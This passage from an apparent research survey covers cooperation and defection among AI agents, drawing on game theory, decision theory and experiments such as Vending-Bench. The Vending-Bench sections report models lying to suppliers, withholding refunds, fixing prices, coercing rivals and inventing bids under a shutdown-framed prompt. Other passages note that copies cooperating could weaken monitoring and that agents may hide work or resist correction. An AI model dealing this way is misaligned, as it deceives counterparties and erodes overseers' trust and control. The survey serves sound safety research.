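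A better reward does not help the developer in this market. A scheduler trained to give its partner's score full weight cooperates, so it loses customers at the same rate as the other cooperators. The defection is structural because it comes from competition in the market, not from a flaw in the agent's design.

Hammond and colleagues list selection pressure as one of seven factors behind failures among AI agents. They expect agents that act and adapt on their own to have a competitive advantage over systems that keep a human involved. If they are right, competition will also remove from oversight some of the people who might have noticed the overbooking. They add that aligning each agent with its own principal won't prevent conflict when the principals want different things.

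### Critch's argument and the reply

Andrew Critch applies this reasoning to a whole economy in his essay on robust agent-agnostic processes, which is also the source of the walking group example in the first section. In his story of a "production web", companies hand more and more of their management to AI software because automated companies negotiate and deliver faster. These companies increasingly trade with each other and gradually use up resources that people need to live. A company that holds back loses business to the others, and the process reaches the same outcome without it. Critch argues that someone who examined each company's software separately could miss the danger.

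But such a process lasts only while the payoffs stay the same, and people change payoffs all the time. If the owner of the cluster deducts more than 2 points for each overbooking, keeping to the quota becomes the better choice whatever the other firm does. Repeated dealing has a similar effect if another round is likely enough, and so does letting agents choose their partners. Suppose a reputation system ensures that agents meet others of their own type in a fraction *a* of rounds and a random partner otherwise. Cooperators then outscore overbookers whenever 2*a* is greater than (1 − *a*)(1 + *x*), which holds for any mix of agents if *a* is above one half. In that case, the population that collapsed in eight rounds would instead fill up with cooperators.

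Critch can accept all of this, since he calls for changes to processes as well as to agents. The remaining dispute is over who would make the changes. Someone has to detect overbooking and collect the fee, and a cluster owner who does so may lose customers to one who doesn't. The reply is therefore strongest where an authority stands outside the competition, as a government does towards firms in its own country, and weaker between states. It also depends on institutions adapting as quickly as the agents spread, and the schedulers in the example needed only eight rounds.

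### Should copies cooperate?

Many AI agents are copies of a few models, which suggests another reason for optimism. If my partner runs on the same model as I do and faces the same choice, we will probably both cooperate or both defect, and we do better if we both cooperate.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made this argument about people in 1983 and called the reasoning "superrational". He tested it by inviting twenty acquaintances to play a single round, each against all the others, with the usual payoffs. Fourteen defected and earned 43 points each, while the six who cooperated earned 15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned 57.

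Suppose an agent expects its partner to make the same choice as it does with probability *p*, whichever choice that is. It then expects 3*p* points if it cooperates and 5 − 4*p* if it defects, so cooperating looks better when the players are alike enough that *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether that prediction is a good reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good result, so it recommends cooperating with a close enough copy. Causal decision theory recommends the action that would cause the best result. My choice doesn't affect what my copy is choosing at the same moment, so this theory treats the copy's move as fixed and recommends defection, however alike we are.

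Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes a test of which decision theory the company's models favour. The models answered an existing set of puzzles on which the theories disagree. Models that understood the theories better agreed more often with evidential decision theory, and agreement also rose when a model reasoned for longer.

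Judging by the transcripts, a third theory may describe the models better. Under functional decision theory, an agent uses the decision procedure that would do best if every copy followed it, which usually favours cooperation between copies too. In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 worked out what this theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded the functional and evidential answers agreed, and it always gave that answer. In the other 12, it concluded they differed, and it chose the functional answer ten times.

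These answers are weak evidence of how the model would act. In one published transcript, it identified the puzzle, named the paper it came from and worked out the "expected answer". A model can give the answer philosophers recommend and still defect when it has a task to complete and a score to maximise.

Training might even push the other way. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning favours causal reasoning, because many of its methods select actions that cause high reward. The schedulers show how this can happen even between copies. Suppose a developer trains a scheduler against a copy of itself, and both keep to the quota with the same probability *x*. Each then averages 1 + 3*x* − *x*², which rises until *x* reaches 1. A method that maximised this average would train both copies to cooperate. But a common way of training agents in such games credits each copy's move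 only with that copy's own score and treats the other copy as part of the environment. The push on *x* is then −(1 + *x*), the same as between strangers, and both copies learn to defect.

Two copies of a model won't necessarily make the same choice either. They may work for different principals, with different instructions and information, and the chance that they choose alike could easily fall below 71 per cent. When copies do choose alike, they may all defect, as agents do in some of the simulated workplaces described later. Cooperation between copies can be dangerous too, and Anthropic notes that models inclined to cooperate with themselves could be harder to use to monitor their own copies.

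### What trained agents have learned

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied this drift in neural networks that had to learn defection as a series of actions. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a delay. Each can fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, but it lets the remaining agent collect apples without competition. Each agent learned only from its own score. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce, but mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful.

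In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt a prey, and both earn more if they are close together when one of them catches it. Larger bonuses for hunting together produced more cooperation. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggest that these agents were better at the skill that was harder to learn in each game: aiming the beam in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

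In Gathering, the agents' behaviour changed with the supply of apples, even though the learning method stayed the same. A developer who trained agents only where apples were plentiful might conclude that the method was safe.

Language models, which have learned from human writing and from training meant to make them helpful, often cooperate at first. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning reduced this cooperation and turned the models into opportunists that could exploit even advanced commercial models. When the researchers instead used a training method that accounts for how an agent's actions affect its partner's later actions, the agents earned more as a group and still resisted exploitation by greedy players.

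Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, changed the reward instead. They trained a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma using a reward based on moral conduct, which could, for example, penalize the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. A model that had already learned a selfish strategy could unlearn it this way, and some of what it learned carried over to other simple games. Both results suggest a design cause, because the researchers changed the training but kept the games the same. Neither experiment tested competition in which customers could choose between the selfish and cooperative agents.

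In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou brought in an audience. They trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, in competition with other sellers, candidates and influencers. The models got better at winning, and their honesty declined:

| Setting | Gain from training | What increased alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
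| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou trained them to succeed with the audience, and the instruction was too weak to counteract that training. This is a design flaw in the sense that a different reward would probably have produced different messages. But real markets and elections also reward audience approval. If a company trained its model for honesty, its advertisements might lose to those of a rival that hadn't.

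The strength of that structural pressure depends on whether deception caused the gains or only rose alongside them, which can't be determined from the percentages. If an honest model could have won nearly as many sales, the market would put little pressure on developers to accept a dishonest one. The figures are also relative increases. A 188.6 per cent increase means nearly three times as much disinformation, which is more alarming if disinformation was already common than if it was rare.

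### Vending-Bench Arena

The closest thing to a test of whether training causes defection comes from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation built by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending business for a simulated year, finding suppliers, bargaining with them by email and setting prices. Its score is its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the simulation includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000.

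In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. The prompt tells each agent to maximise its profits relative to the others'. It adds that only the most profitable will keep operating after the year ends and that the rest face shutdown.

Several Claude models turned ruthless in these simulations. According to the website Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 won a 40 per cent discount by telling a supplier that it bought 500 units a month from that supplier alone, while it was also buying from that supplier's competitors. It also withheld refunds and, in its review of the year, listed this as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. In the Arena, it recruited all three of its own competitors into a price-fixing cartel.

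Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that an early version of the model made a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies, then threatened to cut off the supplies unless it could dictate the competitor's prices. The early version also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that its supplier hadn't billed it for.

Lying to a supplier and withholding a refund are defections because they break the ordinary terms of trade, while forming a price cartel is collusion rather than defection.

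Anthropic then traced part of the problem to its own training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says that the previous model, Opus 4.7, had received training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. The company discovered that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. The new model behaved better and earned less. The card gives these final balances for two settings of how much reasoning the model does:

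| | Maximum effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.7** | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| **Opus 4.8** | $2,992 | $5,787 |

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson writes that the bad behaviours "disappeared" with the training. Anderson is a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research. Andon Labs, which ran the simulation, gives a more mixed account in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It reports that Opus 4.8 no longer lied about refunds or used supplies as leverage, but still fixed prices, though less often than before. In one run the model agreed to a cartel and raised its prices on core drinks by about 34 per cent. It also threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price, the same threat that Green and Porter's cartels relied on.

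The comparison is close to the second step of the test in the first section, which is to change the agent and keep the market the same. Anthropic removed one kind of training but left the simulation and its scoring unchanged, and most of the misconduct stopped. It would have continued if the cause had been accidental or purely structural, and nothing suggests that the lies came from misread messages.

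This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Opus 4.8 also differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways, and Anthropic gives no figures for two models that differ only in this training. Opus 4.8 was also a poor trader. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, accepted prices about twice as high, and often left its machine mostly empty. An agent that trades this poorly has few chances to dictate a competitor's prices, so some of Opus 4.8's better conduct may have been due to a lack of skill.

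Andon Labs also doubts that ethics explained the improvement. When Opus 4.8 turned down a dishonest plan, its reasoning tended to mention the risk of punishment, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about integrity. If Opus 4.8 refused because of that risk, it may not refuse when it expects no penalty.

The third step of the first section's test puts another competent agent under the same incentives, and there is some evidence on this too. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 in the Arena. In a later contest between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. So an agent from another developer could do well there without starting a cartel, which again points away from a structural cause. But the test has to run long enough for the market to respond, and the Arena stops after a year, without any customer replacing an honest agent with a more profitable one.

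The balances show how that replacement might happen, since a business that chose its model by profit alone would have picked Opus 4.7. Much of the money Opus 4.8 lost went to swindlers and overpriced stock, so honesty doesn't explain the whole gap. Andon Labs suspects that at maximum effort Opus 4.8 also reasoned for so long that it lost track of earlier events. The gap was much smaller at high effort, about 27 per cent. The training that taught Anthropic's model to resist cheats had apparently also taught it to cheat. The company said it was working on a way to teach models to resist cheats without teaching them to cheat.

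Two weeks later, some of the behaviour returned with Fable 5. According to Anthropic, it planned to make a competitor dependent on its supplies, and it lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer from elsewhere. It sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and even after allowing for that, it colluded at more than double Opus 4.8's rate. In its reasoning it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then fixed prices anyway, calling it "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even under pressure.

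Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that models pick up bad behaviour when training rewards it, then find reasons that let them avoid seeing themselves as bad. That is a guess about the model's reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the model recognised it was in a simulation and wrote whatever made the profitable action acceptable there. When Fable 5 considered not paying a customer, it pointed out that its customers were part of the simulation. Anthropic doesn't say whether Fable 5 had received a version of the business training, so its relapse isn't evidence for or against the explanation given for Opus 4.7.

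Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls it the company's most aligned model so far on its automated behavioural audit, in which other models test the new one in many invented scenarios. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) then reported that the model had set a record average balance of $11,182 in a vending simulation, while inventing bids from suppliers. A good result on a broad audit evidently doesn't guarantee honest dealing in a competitive market, so developers who want to know whether a model deals honestly there will have to test for it.

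### What each kind of training is expected to teach

Developers now train agents to work in groups, and Anderson describes what different kinds of group training may teach them. Most of these claims are forecasts, and the vending simulations are one of the few cases to check them against. The weight *k*, which measures how much an agent's reward depends on its partner's score, helps to explain the forecasts.

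In fully cooperative training, the agents share a goal and a reward. This corresponds to a *k* of 1, where the schedulers always have an incentive to keep the quota. Anderson's main example is subagent training, in which a model learns to carry out tasks assigned by a model that directs the work. The expected danger is too much cooperation. An agent that has learned to defer to a group may drop its own task for whatever the group is doing, even if its principal would forbid it. OpenAI believes that such training played an important part in one of the incidents described later. Limits on messaging also give agents a reason to develop compressed ways of communicating that people find hard to read.

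Agents can also free-ride when they share a reward. In a large team, one agent's effort barely changes the group's result, so an idle agent can receive nearly the same reward as a busy one and may never learn to contribute.

Developers can deal with idleness by rewarding each agent for its own contribution to the joint task, or for doing better than its teammates. Anderson expects this relative-performance training to teach agents to exaggerate their share of the work, free-ride on others' work, and hide what they have done so that teammates can't claim it. For example, an agent in a research project where all the agents can read each other's code might learn to make its own code hard to follow.

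Rewarding a scheduler for its own score minus its partner's corresponds to a *k* of −1. Its incentive to defect, whatever the partner does, is then 5, up from between 1 and 2 when only its own score counted. Such a reward can also create a conflict where none existed. If an agent could help a teammate without lowering its own score, a reward for that score alone would leave it indifferent, but under a reward for the difference it would learn not to help.

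Competitive training sets agents against rivals with goals of their own, for example by telling them to make money in a market. Anderson expects this to teach agents to exploit others and try to gain power over them, which fits the behaviour of Opus 4.7. It may also make agents harder for their own developers to correct, because an agent that has learned to resist manipulation by its rivals may hold more firmly to whatever goal it currently has.

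Competition need not always teach agents to defect. An agent that repeatedly meets the same rivals, and can recognise them, might learn to reciprocate, as tit for tat does. The Arena gives agents little reason to reciprocate, because its prompt sets profit relative to rivals as the goal and the game ends on a known date. Developers who want agents that resist being cheated and are slow to cheat others could instead train them with partners that remember earlier dealings, in games without a fixed end.

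Anderson argues that adding another model to monitor for lies and penalise them won't be enough while lying still brings high rewards, because the agents will be under pressure to lie more subtly or to collude in hiding their lies. A penalty lowers the reward only for the defections that the monitor catches, so developers would also have to reduce the reward for those it misses.

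## Experiments in small games: when language models defect

In the vending simulations a model could cheat in dozens of ways, and nobody knew exactly what each one was worth. Researchers who want to know the incentives exactly use textbook games instead. They put the rules and payoffs in a prompt, ask a language model for its move, report what the other player did, and ask again. The other player may be a different model, a copy of the same one, or a short program that plays tit for tat. Some researchers call the moves J and F instead of "cooperate" and "defect", so that the model can't choose a move because its name sounds better.

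Such games make the test from the first section easy to run. An experimenter can give a second model the same game and see whether it also defects, or keep the model and change its prompt. Experimenters usually measure the cooperation rate, the share of moves in which a model cooperates.

### A pool with rewards and punishments

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. With all seven in one group, an agent gets back only about 0.23 of each token it contributes.

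Before contributing, each agent chose between two groups. In one, members could spend tokens from a second allowance to reward or punish each other after contributing. A token spent on a reward passed to the recipient, while a token spent on punishment was lost along with three of the recipient's. Without punishment, each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. The prompt contained no goal and no recommendation to contribute.

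The first four models in the table are conventional. The others are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share contributing 5 or less | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
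| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

People in the 2006 experiment that inspired this design contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the opposite.

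The conventional models settled into high contributions. The o1-mini agents left the group with sanctions and ended up contributing nothing. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed about ten tokens whatever happened, while o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung between contributing and free-riding. Agents in the cooperative groups were 63 percentage points more likely to argue for cooperation than agents in groups where contributions declined, who more often appealed to game theory. One o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

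That sentence is correct for a single agent in a single round, but following it was bad for the group. The high-effort o3-mini agents did badly because they punished each other instead. Their contributions of 12.6 tokens should have brought each agent about 47.5 a round, but the punishment destroyed so much that they earned 37, less than if nobody had contributed.

The free-riding seems to come from the models' design, since Llama faced the same payoffs and contributed nearly everything. Reasoning itself is a less convincing cause, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could also afford only one run each of o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini. Because every group consisted of identical agents, Llama never met a free-rider. In a mixed group, o1-mini would have kept its own tokens and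 collected its share of Llama's contributions, which is how cooperators lose ground when customers choose between agents.

### Newer models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models performed similarly in tasks such as auctions and coordination problems, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

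Who developed a model was a better predictor of how often it cooperated than its size, generation or ability to reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5 per cent of moves without extended thinking and 26.5 per cent with it, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by half a percentage point. The trend over time also varied by developer. Cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent across four generations of Google's Flash models. A firm that upgrades its agent could therefore unintentionally change how the agent treats its partners.

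The exact ranking is less reliable. Sixteen models, mostly small ones, played each other as well as fixed strategies, while nine large ones played only fixed strategies, with a single trial for each combination. Both small Claude models were in the first set and all four large ones in the second, so some of the 30-point gap between them may come from the difference in opponents. The results at the extremes are more reliable. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time even after its partner had just cooperated, so more cooperative opponents would hardly have raised its cooperation rate.

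The large Claude models played something close to tit for tat. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8 per cent of rounds after its partner cooperated and in 4.5 per cent after its partner defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate after a defection was only 0.3 per cent. Both rates of cooperation after a defection are far below the one in three that the earlier theory allows with these payoffs. If two players followed Opus 4.6's percentages as fixed rules, that theory's formula for generous tit for tat gives a long-run cooperation rate of only about 38 per cent. Cooperation would not fall that far in a ten-round game, but it could between agents that deal with each other for months.

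Affonso's games also showed that AI models differ in whether they follow backward induction, the argument that players who know which round is last should defect from the start. GPT-5 Nano defected from the start. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its moves through round nine but in none in round ten, so its earlier cooperation did not predict how it would act in the last round. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, where people usually cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time.

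De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found a similar range of endings in 20-round games. Of the newer models they tested (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2), some cooperated to the end and others reliably defected in the last round. These models based their choices mainly on how the partner played and on its reputation. The older models were easier to sway with a picture of the partner's face looking pleased or regretful after each round, which shifted their cooperation by about 11 points.

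### Slow connections

A partner can punish a defection only after learning of it, and messages between agents take time. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma that runs continuously for 60 seconds. Each second, both agents choose whether to cooperate or defect, and they collect the usual 5, 3, 1 or 0 points based on the moves currently in effect. When an agent changes its move, the change takes effect and becomes visible to the other agent only after a fixed delay.

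Suppose actions take effect after a delay of five seconds and one agent switches to defection. Its partner sees the switch only when it takes effect, and even immediate retaliation needs another five seconds to take effect. During those five seconds the defector earns 5 points a second instead of 3, so it gains 10 points before any punishment arrives. With a delay of *d* seconds, it gains 2*d* points.

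The agents ran on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4. Their prompts mentioned the delay and told them to maximise their own reward, and they took advantage of slow responses even though the prompts didn't suggest it. Mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, dropped at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. One-sided exploitation followed the opposite pattern, while mutual defection hardly changed. Both agents always had the same delay, so each was exploiting the time before the other could respond rather than a slower opponent.

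Nishimoto and colleagues explain the recovery by noting that most agents played roughly like tit for tat and soon returned to cooperating after a defection. At moderate delays, a defection set off a long chain of retaliation and counter-retaliation. At 20 seconds, each chain contained few retaliations. A simple program that usually plays tit for tat, and otherwise defects more often the longer the delay, reproduced the U-shaped pattern. The length of the game may also have mattered. With a 20-second delay, even a defection chosen at the start meets no retaliation until second 40, when the researchers began counting outcomes. A longer game would show whether cooperation really recovers.

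The delay is a communication fault that changes the agents' incentives, so most of the exploitation seems structural rather than accidental. Nothing was garbled, and the agents knew about the delay. Removing it would restore cooperation, but it would also take away the 2*d* points, so this doesn't settle whether the defections were accidental or structural.

One agent also mistook its partner's late reply for a forgiving one. It noted, "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience", and defected again. An experimenter could separate the two causes by keeping the delay but telling each agent when its partner had seen its last move. If the exploitation continued, misperception could not be the main cause.

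The agents' design mattered as well. The researchers had given every agent the same personality, very agreeable but careless and anxious, and an entirely selfish goal. They also mention a proof that patient players can keep cooperating despite delays if they wait long enough before responding. So any agent had an incentive to defect, but it didn't have to. With one personality and ten games at each delay, it is hard to say how many other agents would defect.

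### Tournaments in which losers disappear

Most of these experiments leave out the competition that creates structural pressure to defect. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) included it in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They entered language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments with ten classic strategies, starting with two copies of each. In each of five phases, every player played every other, then strategies that scored well gained copies and weak ones lost them. Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models the probability that a match would end after any round.

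When a match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85 per cent of moves and GPT-4o-mini in 88 per cent. At 25 per cent, Gemini fell to 77 per cent and GPT-4o-mini was almost unchanged at 87 per cent. At 75 per cent, when most matches last a single round, Gemini cooperated in 2 per cent of moves and GPT-4o-mini in 96 per cent.

Gemini's defection fits the theory, since even grim trigger needs a 50 per cent chance of another round to deter defection, and here the chance was 25 per cent. GPT-4o-mini kept offering to build trust in matches that were nearly over, and it was extinct by the third phase. At the end, the only players left were 16 copies of Gemini and 8 copies of a version of tit for tat that opens by defecting. Selection had removed the cooperators without changing any player's disposition, as it removed the cooperative schedulers in the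 earlier calculation.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also report that models became more forgiving in a noisy tournament, meaning that they cooperated more often in the round after being exploited. The rate rose from 15.5 to 23.4 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 3.4 to 11.0 per cent for Gemini. This looks like what the theory of noise recommends, and Payne and Alloui-Cros credit Gemini with learning to forgive random defections.

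That reading is doubtful. The "noise" in this tournament was a player that chose at random, and no moves misfired. The organisers put this player back whenever selection removed it, but the models saw only the history of their current match, so they couldn't know that it kept returning. It was also no more common than before, with six copies in total across the five phases of each tournament. The rest of the field did differ, and the models may have forgiven more because different opponents were exploiting them. Each tournament also ran only once. It remains open whether language models become more forgiving when moves do go wrong.

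A last tournament matched three language models against each other, a random player and a program that infers its opponent's strategy. All three models cooperated in more than 92 per cent of moves. Claude 3 Haiku forgave 63 per cent of defections, GPT-4o-mini 47 per cent and Gemini 9 per cent. At this match length, if a player forgives more than about 26 per cent of defections, its partner gains by defecting once and then cooperating again. Gemini, the only model below that limit, did best of the three and grew from four copies to six. But Claude, the most forgiving, gained a copy while GPT-4o-mini lost one, so forgiveness alone didn't determine the results.

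### Losing track of a partner

A model that has seen defections has to work out what kind of partner it is facing. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied this process in a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed strategies, believing that after each round there was a 70 per cent chance of another. The researchers cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked which strategy it thought it was facing and what it would do.

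Reasoning made the model more likely to defect against partners that always cooperated, always defected or played at random, and defecting earned the most against all three. It also made the model more likely to defect against tit for tat, where defecting was a mistake. The probability the model gave to cooperating with tit for tat fell from 71 per cent before reasoning to 35 per cent by the end.

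The trouble usually began when the model defected. Tit for tat defected in return, the model defected again, and mutual defections filled the ten rounds of history that the model could see. It then concluded that its partner always defected. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds against tit for tat in which the model ended with a wrong belief, it had held the right one earlier in the same reasoning and abandoned it. It also expressed less doubt as the game went on, whether or not it was right.

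Staying there lowered the expected score. With a 70 per cent chance of another round, defecting for ever against a tit-for-tat player that is currently retaliating earns an expected 3.3 points. Cooperating once, for zero points in that round, and then continuing to cooperate earns an expected 7. Some people in the Harvard experiment described earlier got stuck in much the same way.

Tit for tat never defects first, so this result is not evidence of how a model responds to betrayal, although it is sometimes cited that way. The model treated punishment for its own defections as aggression. One such mistake would be an accident, but the model made it in nearly half of its rounds against tit for tat, which makes it a design flaw. A larger or differently trained model might not have the same flaw.

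### Rewording the prompt

The most serious methodological objection to this line of work is that small changes in the prompt can change the result. Jinyi Ye, Lei Cao and two co-authors raised this objection in two papers, a position paper in May 2026 and a fuller study in October that draws on the same experimental settings. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that a claim from such a simulation should be no stronger than the checks support.

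*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports an experiment in which two copies of a model played ten rounds of the standard prisoner's dilemma, repeated 30 times for each version of the prompt. The prompt gave both copies a short description of their persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of moves when the description was a paragraph of prose, but in only 23.0 per cent when it was a bulleted list.

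The team also varied whether the prompt described the game in neutral, moral or risk-related terms, and how it presented earlier rounds. The table gives the largest difference each kind of change made, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences small enough to be due to chance.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
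| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Presentation of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

Some of the three kinds of change are more dangerous than others. Changing the persona format can turn a cooperative pair of models into a hostile one, while changing how earlier rounds are presented has little effect.

The prose and the list differ slightly in content as well as format. The list ends with a separate instruction to "stay strategic and competitive", which the prose mentions only in passing. This difference could explain Gemini's lower cooperation with the list, because a third version, which put the list's wording into a table, lowered it by the same amount. It can't explain why GPT-5.2 cooperated in 97 per cent of moves with the table and 23 per cent with the list, since those two versions share nearly all their words.

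Interaction can magnify or hide such differences. Changing the persona from prose to a list moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against fixed opponents and by 75 between two copies, where one agent's defection can set off the other's. Changing it from prose to a table moved cooperation by 59 points against fixed opponents but only about one point between copies. GPT-5.2 with the table persona therefore looks like a near-perfect cooperator or a fairly ruthless player, depending on its opponent.

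### Which results survive

Any single cooperation rate is now hard to take at face value, including the 1.5 and 71.5 per cent at the ends of Affonso's ranking. Affonso shuffled the labels and order of the moves, which guards against some quirks of wording, but did not test different personas or cover stories at scale. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues repeated their game on two of their models with other parameters and a story-like prompt, and Llama still sustained cooperation while o1-mini still didn't. That difference is better supported than the general claim that reasoning makes models less cooperative, which Affonso's results for newer models don't support.

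Comparisons that change only the incentive are more reliable, because the wording stays the same. In two such comparisons, Gemini's cooperation fell from 85 to 2 per cent as matches got shorter, and Gemini 3 Pro's collapsed in the final round. Affonso also found last-round defection, as did de Melo and colleagues, with different prompts and opponents. In several of these studies, most models also cooperated more with partners that cooperated. A new prompt could change the size of these effects but probably wouldn't reverse them. The U-shaped effect of delay is less secure, since it rests on few games and a single persona.

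Small games can therefore show that a given model responds to a known incentive, and roughly in which direction. They can also partly separate the effects of design from those of structure, because researchers can swap in another model and keep the game the same. They can't show how often deployed agents will defect. A deployed agent has a long prompt containing a role, tools and a task, and if bullet points can change cooperation by 75 points, researchers can't apply a rate from a ten-round game to that agent.

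These experiments also cannot establish the models' motives. The written reasoning is an incomplete record, so it is not enough to conclude that o1-mini was selfish or that Opus 4.6 values fairness. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a technique that estimates from a model's internal activity which words it is inclined to produce. In about 74 per cent of rounds, the technique detected words such as "exploit" that never appeared in the text.

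In a prisoner's dilemma, a model that calculates well and a model that is indifferent to its partner both defect, so a defection alone can't distinguish them. De Melo and colleagues added a game in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The newer models almost always cooperated in it, but the older ones did not, which suggests that some of the older models' defections in the dilemma had little to do with its incentives. This game still rewards cooperation, so it can't show whether an agent would help a partner when helping doesn't affect its own payoff.

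## An experiment in which helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents help when they have nothing to gain or lose. They told the agents to work for the group and set up the task so that no agent lost anything by helping, yet some models still finished less than a fifth of the work that full cooperation would have allowed.

### Ten agents and a hundred facts

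Ten copies of one model play the staff of an invented company for 20 rounds. The company's information is divided into 100 pieces, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, and each agent starts with pieces that nobody else has. Every agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces that the program picks at random. An agent that starts with ten pieces has about one chance in 19,000 of holding all four for a given task, so it has to ask other agents for the ones it lacks.

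A public directory lists who holds each piece, so agents know whom to ask. On its turn, an agent can make as many requests and send as many pieces as it likes, at no charge. When it sends a piece, it keeps a copy. An agent that has all four pieces can submit the task, earn $10,000 and receive a new task. Agents can also send a false figure, which halves the revenue from the recipient's task at no cost to the sender.

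Every agent is prompted to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others. The best strategy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. An agent that asks in one round can submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in a run. A simple program that followed this strategy averaged 204, slightly more than 200 because pieces spread and agents sometimes already held what a new task needed. Yadav and colleagues treat 204 as the ceiling.

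### A group instruction and an individual payoff

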